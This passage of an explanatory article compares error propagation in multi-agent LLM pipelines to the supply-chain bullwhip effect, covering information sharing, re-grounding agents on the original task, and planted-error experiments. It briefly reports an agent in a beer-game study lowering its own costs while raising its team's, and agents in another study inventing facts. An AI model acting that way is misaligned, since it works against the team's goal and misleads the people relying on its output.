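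The effect of access to the source is the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments varied only access. Access also helps only if the agent uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs and finds that agents often had the means to notice the error. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error that no agent had used. Across all 95 runs, the median distance between the origin of an error and its first symptom was five recorded steps. These errors persisted outside a laboratory chain, though a sample of failures leaves out the errors that agents caught in time. Errors also accumulated in 26 of the runs, where a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure.

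### Looking for a gain above 1

None of these experiments demonstrates a gain above 1 for a single error. The planted name comes closest to a proper test, and its gain was about 1. Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors shrank on average, but 7.3% of claims got worse from one agent to the next, so amplification may sometimes happen. However, they had no matching run without the error, and an imprecise scoring method would make some claims seem worse by chance.

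The experiments also leave out errors that later agents use in calculations, which are the kind most likely to grow. In the bus pipeline, one wrong price leads the analyst agent to produce three wrong figures. The agent's arithmetic is right, so a better model would not prevent this unless it checked the price.

To measure this, an experimenter could plant the wrong price in half of the runs and count the false statements after each agent. The count would almost certainly rise at the analyst. The comparison with supply chains depends on whether it keeps rising after that. If the writer agent only restates the three figures and the reviewer agent leaves them alone, the gain returns to 1 and the count stops growing. The bullwhip effect grows along the whole chain because every firm forecasts and reorders. Errors in a text pipeline would grow the same way only if each agent drew new conclusions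 from the previous agent's mistakes.

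## What information sharing achieves in supply chains

Supply chain researchers have many times compared the same chain with and without shared data, using mathematical models, experiments with students and, recently, language models. None of the experiments on text made a comparison like this, in which only what the agents can see changes. In supply chains, sharing usually makes orders steadier, but some amplification remains, and the firm that shares its data often isn't the one that benefits.

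### What a firm can share

An order on its own is hard to interpret. If a wholesaler who normally receives orders for 4 cases gets one for 20, customers may be buying more, or the retailer may be refilling empty shelves after a bad month. These explanations require different responses, and other data can help the wholesaler tell which is right.

| Shared data | What another stage can infer from it |
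|---|---|
| Customer demand | Whether sales have really changed |
| Stock and backlog | Whether a large order is refilling a gap, and when the next one is likely |
| Forecasts | Changes that have not yet reached the sales figures, such as a planned promotion |
| Capacity | How much of a large order will actually arrive |

The first two are records, which a partner can check against deliveries. Forecasts are opinions about the future, so a firm can exaggerate them without obviously lying. Unlike the others, capacity data travel from later stages to earlier ones, where they can prevent some inflated orders but can also set off a rush of orders.

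### Lead times that add up

Chen and colleagues compared two otherwise identical chains. In one, the retailer sends every stage the actual customer sales each week. In the other, each later stage sees only its neighbour's orders. In both chains, every stage follows the order-up-to rule, averages the last p weeks of data and sets a target that covers L weeks.

The shop that usually sold 20 cases a week ordered 27 after selling 25. If the wholesaler and the distributor use the same five-week average and two-week target, and both can see the shop's sales, each raises its target by 2 cases, as the shop did. Each adds those 2 cases to the order it receives, so the wholesaler orders 29 and the distributor orders 31.

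When the shop doesn't share demand data, the wholesaler averages the shop's orders. The order for 27 raises that average by 1.4 and the wholesaler's target by 2.8, so the wholesaler orders 29.8. The distributor then reacts to a larger jump than the wholesaler did. Five weeks later, when the unusual week drops out of the averages, the dip is also deeper.

| Stage | Unusual week, demand shared | Five weeks later, demand shared | Unusual week, not shared | Five weeks later, not shared |
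|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 27 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Wholesaler | 29 | 16 | 29.8 | 14.4 |
| Distributor | 31 | 14 | 33.7 | 8.2 |

With sharing, the order of any stage follows the equation for a single shop, except that L becomes the total for all stages up to that point:

order = latest sales + (total L ÷ p) × (latest sales − sales p weeks earlier)

The variance ratio between that stage's orders and customer demand is therefore

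variance ratio = 1 + 2 × (total L)/p + 2 × (total L)²/p²

For three stages with L = 2 and p = 5, the total lead time is 6 and the ratio is 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28. Without sharing, the ratios of the stages multiply to at least 9.5, and the actual value is about 13.5. Sharing therefore removes more than half of the variance at the distributor.

The advantage of sharing information grows with the length of the chain. After ten such stages, the ratio would be 41 with sharing and at least 1,800 without it. With sharing, each stage still adds its own reaction to customer demand but no longer reacts to its neighbour's reaction. The factor by which the ratio grows at each stage therefore falls from 2.12 at the first stage to 1.62 at the third and 1.20 at the tenth, as expected when reactions accumulate rather than multiply.

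Some amplification remains because every stage still has to forecast demand and hold stock to cover its own delivery wait, so all three raise their stock targets in response to what turns out to be one unusual week of demand. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* therefore concludes that sharing demand information reduces the bullwhip effect but does not eliminate it.

The comparison also assumes that all stages forecast and order the same way. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang had pointed out that firms with identical data may still use different forecasting methods and buying practices, which could bring back some of the distortion.

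Safety stock can also cancel much of the gain from sharing. Chen and colleagues report that firms often build it into the lead time, so that a retailer who waits three weeks for goods holds four weeks of forecast demand. If each of the three stages in the example covered one extra week, the total L would rise from 6 to 9 and the ratio from 6.28 to about 11.1, which would undo two-thirds of the reduction from sharing. If each target had to cover only one week, the ratio after three stages would be about 3.8 even without sharing.

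### Why estimates of its value differ

Two well-known papers disagree about how much supply chains can save by sharing data. Lee, So and Tang (2000), in *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain*, modelled a retailer and a manufacturer and concluded that sharing demand data can be very valuable. Cachon and Fisher (2000), in *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information*, modelled one supplier with several identical retailers and calculated that making full use of shared data lowered the chain's costs by only 2.2% on average.

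Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about customer demand. In the model by Lee, So and Tang, high sales one week tend to be followed by high sales the next, so this week's sales help predict next week's. In the model by Cachon and Fisher, sales vary around a constant average, so a jump in sales doesn't help the supplier predict future demand from customers. Data on the retailers' stock can still help the supplier predict their next orders, but the benefit is smaller.

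The two results also measure different things, one the manufacturer's savings and the other the whole chain's costs. If a manufacturer bears a fifth of all costs and sharing cuts its costs by 20%, the whole chain saves only 4%.

The higher estimate is also open to objection because the manufacturer in Lee, So and Tang's model forecasts the retailer's orders without working back to the sales behind them. Raghunathan showed in 2001 that the benefit of sharing information becomes insignificant if the manufacturer makes full use of what it already knows.

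The shop in the example shows how a supplier can do this. Its order is always 1.4 times its latest sales minus 0.4 times its sales five weeks earlier. A wholesaler who knows this rule, and knows that the shop sold 20 cases five weeks ago, can solve

27 = 1.4 × latest sales − 0.4 × 20

and finds that the shop sold 25 cases. Receiving the sales data as well would add nothing.

But the calculation works only if the shop keeps to its rule. If the manager adds 3 cases on a hunch and orders 30, the wholesaler will conclude that the shop sold about 27. Orders reveal even less about sales when the shop buys by the truckload. In *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015) used both data and theory and found that sales data are valuable to a supplier because real orders deviate from the replenishment policy. By the same reasoning, shared data should be worth more when the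 firms, or AI agents, placing the orders are less predictable.

Even so, a firm may save more by using information technology to process orders faster and more cheaply than by using it to share data. Cachon and Fisher calculated that cutting lead times nearly in half reduced costs by 21% on average and cutting batches in half reduced them by 22%, each about ten times the saving from shared data. They limit this conclusion to the settings they studied. A firm whose sales can double in a month has more to learn from its customers' data than a firm in their model does.

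### Students who could see everyone's stock

These models assume that firms follow sensible rules, but people in the beer game don't. Croson and Donohue therefore repeated their experiment with 11 new teams. The only change was a bar chart on each player's screen, updated every week, that showed the stock or backlog at all four stages. In theory, the chart was useless, since everyone again knew the pattern of demand and should have passed each order along.

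In practice it helped, and it helped mainly the stages far from the customer.

| Stage | Order variance without the chart | Order variance with the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The reduction for distributors may be somewhat overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, Croson and Donohue give ratios between stages that imply a variance of about 39 for distributors without the chart, which would make the reduction 41%. This doesn't change the overall pattern. The reduction in variance was statistically significant for distributors and factories together but not for retailers and wholesalers.

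The bullwhip effect persisted. With the chart, variance rose in 69% of the steps between stages, compared with 82% without it, and the factory's orders had 3.6 times the variance of the retailer's, compared with 5.4 times. When Croson and Donohue compared the ratios at all the steps together, they found no significant difference between the two experiments. Only the step from wholesaler to distributor showed clearly less amplification.

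The chart did not correct the players' main mistake either. Of the 44 players, 42 still gave less weight to beer in transit than to beer in stock. On average, an extra case in transit reduced the next order by 0.03 cases, the same as before.

Croson and Donohue suggest that the improvement came instead from the later stages, which used the chart to interpret and anticipate their customers' orders. A distributor who receives an order for 20 cases can see on the chart that the wholesaler has a backlog of 12 and conclude that most of the order is meant to clear it. The distributor then has less reason to expect another order for 20 next week. The retailer has much less use for the chart because it already sees customer demand directly.

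If this explanation is right, a company that can afford to track stock at only some stages should start near the customer and send the data towards the factory. Croson and Donohue proposed this but did not test it. A test could use a game in which players see only the retailer's stock.

### Letting the supplier decide

A retailer can share data to help a supplier interpret its orders, or it can stop ordering and let the supplier decide what to send. Under the second arrangement, called vendor-managed inventory, the retailer gives the supplier its sales and stock figures.

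Campbell Soup ran a scheme of this kind in the 1990s. Every morning, retailers sent the company their demand for its products and the stock in their distribution centres. Campbell forecast demand and worked out which products to replenish, keeping each retailer's stock between upper and lower limits agreed with that retailer.

Letting the supplier decide when to restock removes a handoff where distortion can enter. A shop manager who no longer places orders can't forget stock that is already on the way, round up to a full truck, or ask for 320 cases in the hope of getting 80. The supplier also gains some freedom over timing. If a retailer's stock can be anywhere between 50 and 100 cases, the supplier can deliver on whichever day suits its trucks and factory.

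Moving the ordering decision to another stage does not shorten the wait for goods. In the three-stage example, if the wholesaler takes over the shop's orders and both stages keep their two-week targets, the wholesaler's own order after the unusual week is still 29 cases, because there are still four weeks of demand to cover. Chen and colleagues found similarly that if the stages already share demand data, managing echelon stock (a stage's own stock plus everything between it and the customer) does not change the variance of orders. Moving the decision therefore helps most where the previous decision-maker was ordering badly.

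Centralizing control of stock may even increase the swings. Qu and Raff (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Inventory Control in Supply Chains and the Bullwhip Effect*, model a chain in which either the firm nearer the customer controls the stock or control is centralized. In their model, the bullwhip effect is more likely, and larger, under central control. Central control isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because letting production vary can be the cheapest policy when running out of stock is expensive, as in Bray and Mendelson's model.

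The retailer also has to trust the supplier. Bristol-Myers Squibb filled its distributors' warehouses to improve its quarterly sales, and it could have done this even more easily if it had been placing their orders. An upper limit on stock, like Campbell's, protects against such overstocking, as does a contract under which the supplier owns the goods until the retailer sells them.

### Forecasts that invite exaggeration

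The retailer may see little reason to share information. Croson and Donohue cite four theoretical studies, including those by Lee, So and Tang and by Cachon and Fisher, that all conclude the supplier saves more than its retailers do. A retailer that pays for the computer system may want a lower price in return. Croson and Donohue note that the savings could end up with whichever firm has more bargaining power, or with customers.

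A firm may withhold its forecasts or share dishonest ones. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, studied a buyer of customised chip-making machines and its suppliers. These machines take a long time to build, so the buyer tells suppliers early what it expects to need and revises the figures before placing a firm order. The buyer loses little by inflating a forecast, and doing so may persuade a supplier to reserve more capacity.

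Terwiesch and colleagues found that suppliers punished buyers for unreliable forecasts by giving them worse service, and buyers punished suppliers for poor service by sending them more inflated forecasts. Each side's response gives the other a reason to continue.

A buyer who needs 8 machines may forecast 10. If the supplier has learned that this buyer usually takes four-fifths of its forecast, it prepares 8. A constant exaggeration like this does no harm, because the supplier can correct for it. But an honest forecast of 8 would now get the buyer only about 6 machines, so it has to keep exaggerating. And if the buyer exaggerates more whenever it fears a shortage, the supplier can't tell whether a forecast of 12 reflects growing demand or fear. The forecast then distorts demand much as an inflated order does.

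Sales records are harder to inflate than forecasts, because a shop would have to falsify its accounts. But they can't replace forecasts completely, because they don't show next month's promotion or a new factory that will need machines in a year. For that kind of information, suppliers have to rely on contracts that make a forecast partly binding, or on a long relationship in which the buyer values a reputation for honesty more than one extra machine.

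### AI agents with shared stock data

The AI agents in the beer game had no forecasts to exaggerate, but they could use data from other stages. In a second set of games, Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the stock and backlog at all four stages, much as the chart in Croson and Donohue's experiment did. In both sets, only the retailer saw customer demand. The table shows how much sharing reduced order variance and average cost in teams whose agents all used the same model.

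| Team | Reduction in mean order variance | Reduction in median order variance | Reduction in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 14% | 27% |

Variance fell for all four teams, and each reduction was statistically significant. Students who had played the same game at two universities responded less consistently. Sharing information lowered their median variance by 14% at one university and 36% at the other, and only the larger reduction was significant. The mean variance halved at one university and quadrupled at the other because a few enormous orders determined it.

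The gap between the mean and the median for GPT-5 suggests that sharing information mostly prevented the worst cases. The typical GPT-5 agent became only slightly steadier, but the standard deviation of the agents' variances fell from 46 to 9. An agent that can see plenty of stock at its supplier may be less likely to over-order after one late delivery, though Jiang and colleagues did not check individual orders for this.

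As with the students, all teams of agents continued to underweight beer in transit when they shared data. But sharing did change the effect of placing a single reasoning model at a later stage. Without shared data, this model had lowered its own costs while raising the team's. Jiang and colleagues no longer saw this pattern with shared data, and they conclude that sharing aligned the agents' incentives with the team's.

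The improvement may also come from the instructions. The agents with shared data were told to use the data to make "globally optimal decisions", while the other agents were told to rely only on their own situation. That instruction might make an agent order less selfishly even if the data don't help it. A third set of games with the instruction but without the data would show how much of the improvement came from each.

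### Less data for stronger models

Long and colleagues tested sharing several kinds of data. They added an orchestrator that could see the whole chain and passed selected information to the four agents but made no decisions itself. It first sent every agent that week's customer purchases, which is close to the sharing in Chen and colleagues' formula.

| Model | Average cost without sharing | With current customer demand | Change |
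|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | −25% |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | −7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | −38% |

Costs fell for every model, but the smaller reductions are uncertain because costs vary so much between runs. If each average comes from 30 games and costs vary as much as they did in the 25-week games, chance alone could easily produce a 7% difference and could just possibly produce an 18% difference.

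Next, the orchestrator gave the agents five weeks of customer demand data and an analysis of how much demand had varied. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, to 2,171, a far larger cut than the current week's figure had produced. The more advanced models did worse with the history than with the current figure alone. Long and colleagues think the extra information distracted the models. The analysis may also have made a single jump in demand from 4 cases to 8 look like the start of a turbulent period, which would justify a larger safety stock.

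Long and colleagues report that data on stock and on beer in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This contradicts the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose agents all became steadier when they could see one another's stock. The two experiments used different models, instructions and customer demand, any of which could explain the disagreement. The evidence that stock data help is stronger for now, because Jiang and colleagues publish figures for every team, while Long and colleagues give none for this part. A developer would still be wise to test each kind of data on the model they plan to use.

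Information sharing also overlaps with other remedies. For GPT-5 mini, a spending cap alone reduced the average cost to 1,608, and sharing customer demand data as well reduced it only to 1,596, presumably because the cap had already blocked most of the orders that better information would have prevented. But adding this data to the cap saved another 14% for Llama 4 Maverick and 8% for the Qwen model.

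Long and colleagues rightly argue that sharing information mainly reduces the variance that comes from customers and cannot eliminate the agents' decision noise, but in their linear model sharing can stop that noise from growing. An agent that forecasts from customer demand doesn't raise its target when its neighbour accidentally orders 3 cases too many. It passes on only the 3 extra cases, so the gain is 1.

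In the earlier example with four equally noisy agents, decisions contributed at least 55.9 to the factory's variance. If all four agents forecast from customer demand instead, decisions would contribute 8, the figure for accumulation alone, and the contribution from customers would fall from 45.7 to 12.2. Language models may not behave like this, since an agent that knows what customers are buying can still overreact to a large order from its neighbour. An experimenter could test this by adding a few cases to one retailer order in half of the games and comparing how much the resulting difference grows with and without shared demand.

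## Showing every agent the original task

The original task in a text pipeline corresponds to customer demand in a supply chain. Re-grounding means showing a later stage the original task along with the previous stage's message. This is usually much easier than sharing sales data, because no firm has to disclose its records.

A wholesaler who can see what customers buy stops reacting to the retailer's overreaction, so the gain falls. Showing an agent the original task helps differently, by letting it restore something the previous agent left out. Experiments from 2026 measured this benefit by running the same pipeline with and without access to the original task.

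### What a later agent cannot recover

Suppose two councils ask about electric buses, and only one insists that fares must not rise. If the researcher agent's findings don't mention fares, the analyst agent may receive the same two pages in both cases. However capable it is, it then has no basis for giving the councils different answers unless it has another source, such as their original questions.

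*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no pipeline without loops can do better than a decision-maker who sees all the information entering the pipeline and uses it perfectly. Passing messages between agents adds nothing to that information and may lose some of it.

The losses add up along a chain. They can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

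total loss = loss at the first handoff + loss at the second handoff + …

Each term is the information about the right answer that the previous message contained and the new one lacks, so it can't be negative. Suppose the original task determines which of four equally likely answers is right. The first agent's message leaves two answers possible, and the second agent's message leaves all four. Each handoff loses one bit, and the best possible success rate falls from 100% to 50% and then to 25%. If the last agent also sees the original task, the best possible rate is 100% again. Losses add up across handoffs, but nothing in the formula makes an early loss grow at later ones.

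Real agents don't use information perfectly, so a second agent can improve on the first without learning anything new, for example by correcting its arithmetic. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

error rate = lowest rate possible with the available information + extra errors from using it badly

Rereading the same message can reduce only the extra errors, whereas opening another source can also lower the minimum.

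### A multiple-choice test without the choices

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, included an experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. In chains where only the first agent saw the question, accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. Guessing among the four options would average 25%.

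Much of the fall came from the instructions, so these figures don't show how much a handoff normally reduces performance. The first agent in the three-agent chain had to describe what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. If the description left out the four options, no later agent could match the letters to the answers.

Accuracy was higher when the agents passed on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents reached 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. But by giving probabilities, the first agent had in effect answered the question, and the others only had to pass its answer on.

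Access to a source helps when the source contains something the agent lacks. Ao and colleagues also asked single agents about 200 fictional entities, and accuracy rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when the agents could look the entities up. On the MMLU questions, an agent with access to Wikipedia scored 87.2%, no better than without it, presumably because the model already knew most of what it needed.

### The same pipeline with and without the problem

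In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of re-grounding more carefully. They tested 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two maths collections, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. In their main pipeline, the first of four agents lists the quantities and the question, and the others set up the calculation and work out the answer.

In the strict version, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. In the re-grounded version, it also saw the original problem. The model, the agents' instructions and the limit on answer length stayed the same. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax. They excluded MMLU because the handoff lost the answer options, the same weakness that makes the earlier experiment hard to interpret.

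The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by the model with the largest difference and by the three newest models. In a single call, the model attempts the whole problem.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

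Re-grounding clearly helped 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. The remaining model could not handle texts long enough for a fair comparison. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap.

Bu and colleagues tested whether the longer prompt that comes with re-grounding improves answers by itself. They gave three models a version of each GSM-Hard problem with nearly every word blanked out but the layout intact. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1 point lower than with no re-grounding. Showing half the words gave almost none of the full benefit, and showing three-quarters gave between 15% and 40% of it. This is unsurprising, since one missing phrase can make a maths problem unsolvable.

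### Numbers without relationships

Suppose a problem reads: "Anna has 12 apples. Ben has 3 fewer than twice as many. How many does Ben have?" The answer is 2 × 12 − 3 = 21. An agent asked to list the quantities and the question may write "12; 3; how many apples does Ben have?" Every item is correct, but the next agent could just as well conclude that Ben has 9 apples or 15.

Bu and colleagues varied this one instruction in a three-stage pipeline. Some versions asked the agent for only the quantities and the question, while others also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The agent wrote its answer as either prose or a list. The table shows how many points re-grounding then added for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. A small number means the handoff had lost little.

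| What the agent had to pass on | In prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the agent wrote a list, asking it for the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. For seven of the nine, the loss was smaller with prose than with a list, perhaps because writing a sentence about two numbers without relating them is hard.

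An agent told to list only the quantities is following its instructions when it drops the rest of the brief, whereas Zeng's agents had to copy the whole brief. Changing the instruction is easier than changing the pipeline, but it works only if the developer can foresee what later agents will need.

### Re-grounding after the loss

A developer who can show the original problem to only one later agent might choose the earliest, since the others build on its work. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the first agent restated the problem in full and the second condensed it into a list for the third. They showed the original problem to either the second agent or the third.

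Re-grounding the third agent worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both sets of problems. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third agent raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25 points from re-grounding every later agent, while re-grounding the second lowered it by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the second agent was worse than no re-grounding for all seven models on MATH-500, but for only three on GSM-Hard.

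The second agent gained little from seeing the original task because it already had a full restatement, and it could pass on what it did gain only through its own condensed list. In the bus pipeline, if the analyst agent reduces ten pages to a table, the writer agent needs the council's question more than the analyst does.

It is harder to predict from the instructions alone which agent will lose the most accuracy. Bu and colleagues set out a rule in advance: an agent loses accuracy if it receives condensed input and is not allowed to infer the missing parts. The rule failed on new pipelines, where agents that were free to reason lost the most. They recommend re-grounding one agent at a time and measuring the result.

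### An error in the first message

The strict pipeline loses accuracy even when no agent makes a mistake. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether re-grounding also helps when there is a mistake. The researchers used a program to add a false step and a wrong answer to the first agent's message in a four-stage pipeline. They then re-grounded none, one, two or all three of the later agents, starting with the one that received the faulty message. The table shows the percentage of 120 GSM-Hard problems solved.

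| Model | No error, none re-grounded | No error, all re-grounded | Error, none re-grounded | Error, one re-grounded | Error, all re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 86.7 | 20.8 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 38.3 | 13.3 | 25.8 | 36.7 |

When the error was present, re-grounding raised accuracy by 23 to 39 points. The first re-grounded agent accounted for more than four-fifths of that gain with three of the models and about half with Llama.

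Only part of this gain is recovery from the planted error. With Qwen3-14B, re-grounding added 30 points even without a planted error, because it also made up for what the handoffs normally lose. Phi-4 provides the cleanest test, since re-grounding didn't help it when no error was planted. The planted error reduced the Phi-4 pipeline's correct answers by 77% without re-grounding and by 29% with it. Llama solved so few problems even without the error that the error caused no measurable loss.

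Unlike the wrong name in Zeng's experiment, this error affected the later agents' calculations and reached the final answer. Agents that had the original problem often stopped it. The experiment does not show whether the error grew on the way, because an answer here is only right or wrong.

Agents that saw the original problem did not always stop the error, even though they had everything needed to solve the problem from scratch. With Phi-4, the re-grounded pipeline solved 58.3% of the problems when it received the faulty message and 79.2% when Bu and colleagues replaced that message with a line containing no information. The agents had evidently given more weight to the faulty message than to the original problem. The two Qwen models showed no clear difference in this test.

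The study also included an inspector, an extra agent that reviews the work. Giving the inspector the original problem raised accuracy under the planted error by 36 to 61 points. An inspector without the problem corrected no answers with the two Qwen models, as one would expect if rereading a faulty message adds no information. In pipelines with no planted error, an inspector without the problem reduced accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama.

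### Passing on the whole history

Instead of repeating the task, a developer could show each agent everything that earlier agents have written. Bu and colleagues also tested this, without including the original problem. When no error was planted, the full history raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%, so the earlier messages contained useful material that the latest one had dropped.

With the error, Qwen3-14B scored 21.7% when agents saw the full history and 20.8% when they didn't, and the other three models did no better with the history either. The error was in the first message, so the history let every later agent read it directly. When the agents could also see the original problem, Qwen3-14B scored 60% with or without the history.

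An agent's history records what happened in the pipeline, including the mistakes. Sharing it is like showing a factory's managers every order in the chain but not what customers bought. They could see where an unusual order began, but not whether there was a good reason for it.

### When one call is enough

If seeing the original problem helps so much, it may be simpler to give it to one agent instead of a chain. In *The Decomposition Tax*, even the re-grounded pipelines scored an average of 7 points below a single call and beat it in only 127 of 444 comparisons. The true gap may be larger, because some models reached the length limit before finishing their single-call answer. In the study with planted errors, a re-grounded pipeline with no planted error scored about the same as a single call for three models and 13 points lower for Llama.

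Other experiments had similar results. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that could search for information directly with agents that could or had to delegate the work. Across 32 combinations of models and questions, optional delegation was less accurate than a single agent in 22 and more accurate in 7. Forced delegation was less accurate in 21 and more accurate in 10. According to Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*, the Stanford researchers Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat a team with the same computing budget.

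This is a good reason not to split a task that fits comfortably into one prompt, such as a maths problem of a few sentences. It matters less when one agent cannot do the whole job, for instance because the sources are too long to read at once, or because the agent that searches the web should not have access to the council's accounts. Those pipelines still have handoffs, which re-grounding can make less harmful.

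### What the original task leaves out

A maths problem also makes re-grounding look more effective than it is on tasks like the council's, because it contains everything needed for the answer. The council's question doesn't include bus prices or battery ranges. An analyst agent that sees the question can notice that the findings ignore fares, but it can't restore the warning about winter range that the researcher agent left out unless it also has the web page where the researcher read it.

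Showing every agent all the sources would use a lot of tokens. In the study with planted errors, the problems were short, and re-grounding one agent added only 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 920 per problem with Qwen3-14B. Re-grounding all three added 216. But if the council's brief and its attachments came to 100,000 tokens, showing them to three later agents would add 300,000 tokens to every run.

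More text can also distract an agent. Llama scored 7.5 points lower with the full history than without it, even when it could see the original problem. Long and colleagues suspected that the longer demand history in the beer game was also a distraction.

A later agent can instead open a source only when it needs to, and the handoff can help it decide when. Ao and colleagues describe a service center that can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for one. An agent that has read a provider list could report whether a particular provider is available, or whether any provider is. If the particular provider is available, the plan is complete. If the agent reports only that some provider is available, the coordinator still has to look up a name, but it knows which record will contain one. The two reports are equally short and accurate but leave different work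 for the next agent. In the bus pipeline, a link beside each figure in the findings would similarly show a later agent which source to open.

A shared source can also be wrong. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, errors in a shared source did far more damage than misinforming a single agent. Suppose the council's brief mentions 40 buses but the town has 50. The researcher might find the correct number and pass it on, but with re-grounding, the writer may notice that the report disagrees with the brief and change the number back to 40. Developers can reduce this risk by telling agents to rely on the brief for what the council wants, but not for facts they can look up.

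### Stronger models and other kinds of task

All the models in both studies by Bu and colleagues were fairly small, and the four models in the study with planted errors ran with their reasoning mode off. A much stronger model might write better notes for the next agent even when its instructions ask only for a list. The three newest models in *The Decomposition Tax* lost 23 points on average, compared with 34 for three older ones. But Gemma 4 12B still lost 37 points, although it could solve 86.5% of the problems in one call, so being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee a good handoff.

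Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single copy of a model that had all the information needed for a task with two copies that each had part of it and had to solve the task by exchanging messages. The weakest of the eleven models lost about half of their success when they had to coordinate. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best ones lost some. In failed conversations, agents often invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these faults closed a substantial part of the gap.

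The agents in that experiment could ask each other questions, which agents in a one-way chain can't do, so the size of the loss may be different in such a chain. The result still makes it unlikely that stronger models will remove the problem entirely, since no model can recover information that is in neither its input nor its training.

The kind of task probably matters more than these figures suggest. On a simple non-mathematical task with letters, Bu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from re-grounding in all four comparisons they could make, though these involved only two models. They also point out that no widely used multi-agent framework restricts agents to the previous message by default. AutoGen, for example, passes on the conversation, including the task. The 40-point loss is therefore best read as what can happen when a developer removes the task, on purpose or to save tokens,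 rather than as the usual loss in a pipeline.

### What developers recommend

Before these measurements appeared, developers had been debating how much context agents should share. In 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to the online guide *Cognition / Devin*, the essay advised developers to share the full record of an agent's work instead of individual messages. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan explained how important information gets lost between agents, as in a game of telephone.

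The essay's example was a copy of the video game Flappy Bird, built by two agents that could not see each other's work. In *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, harryfloyd recounts that the obvious fix, giving each agent the full task, also failed. The task doesn't include the choices agents make as they work. If it doesn't specify a style, one agent may paint a realistic background while the other draws a cartoon bird, and neither can learn what the other has done by rereading the task.

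A full record would include those choices, but it would also pass on any mistakes, as the full message history did in the experiment with planted errors. Cognition has since moved towards avoiding conflicting choices instead of sharing every one. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. gu-log's *multi-agent* summarises the new rule as letting only one agent write while the others advise. One of these advisers reviews code without starting from the writer's history. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

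Anthropic's advice is closer to this than the two companies' earlier debate suggests. According to gu-log, Anthropic's guide recommends using several agents when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when work can proceed in parallel, and when agents need different specialties. The first is a reason to share less. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) compares the two companies' advice and concludes that both warn against agents making conflicting decisions from partial context. It recommends starting with a single agent.

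Both companies base this advice on experience with products, not on controlled tests of re-grounding. It is still consistent with the experiments if one distinguishes the task from the history. The analyst agent in the bus pipeline should probably see the council's question, the researcher's findings and links to the pages behind them. It has much less use for the researcher's forty searches, unless one of them led to a decision that the analyst has to respect.

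## Checks between stages

Bu and colleagues found that agents may trust a faulty handoff even when they can see the original task. A developer can therefore add a check, a separate step in which a program, a person or another agent compares a handoff with something else and then corrects it or sends it back.

### How a check lowers gain

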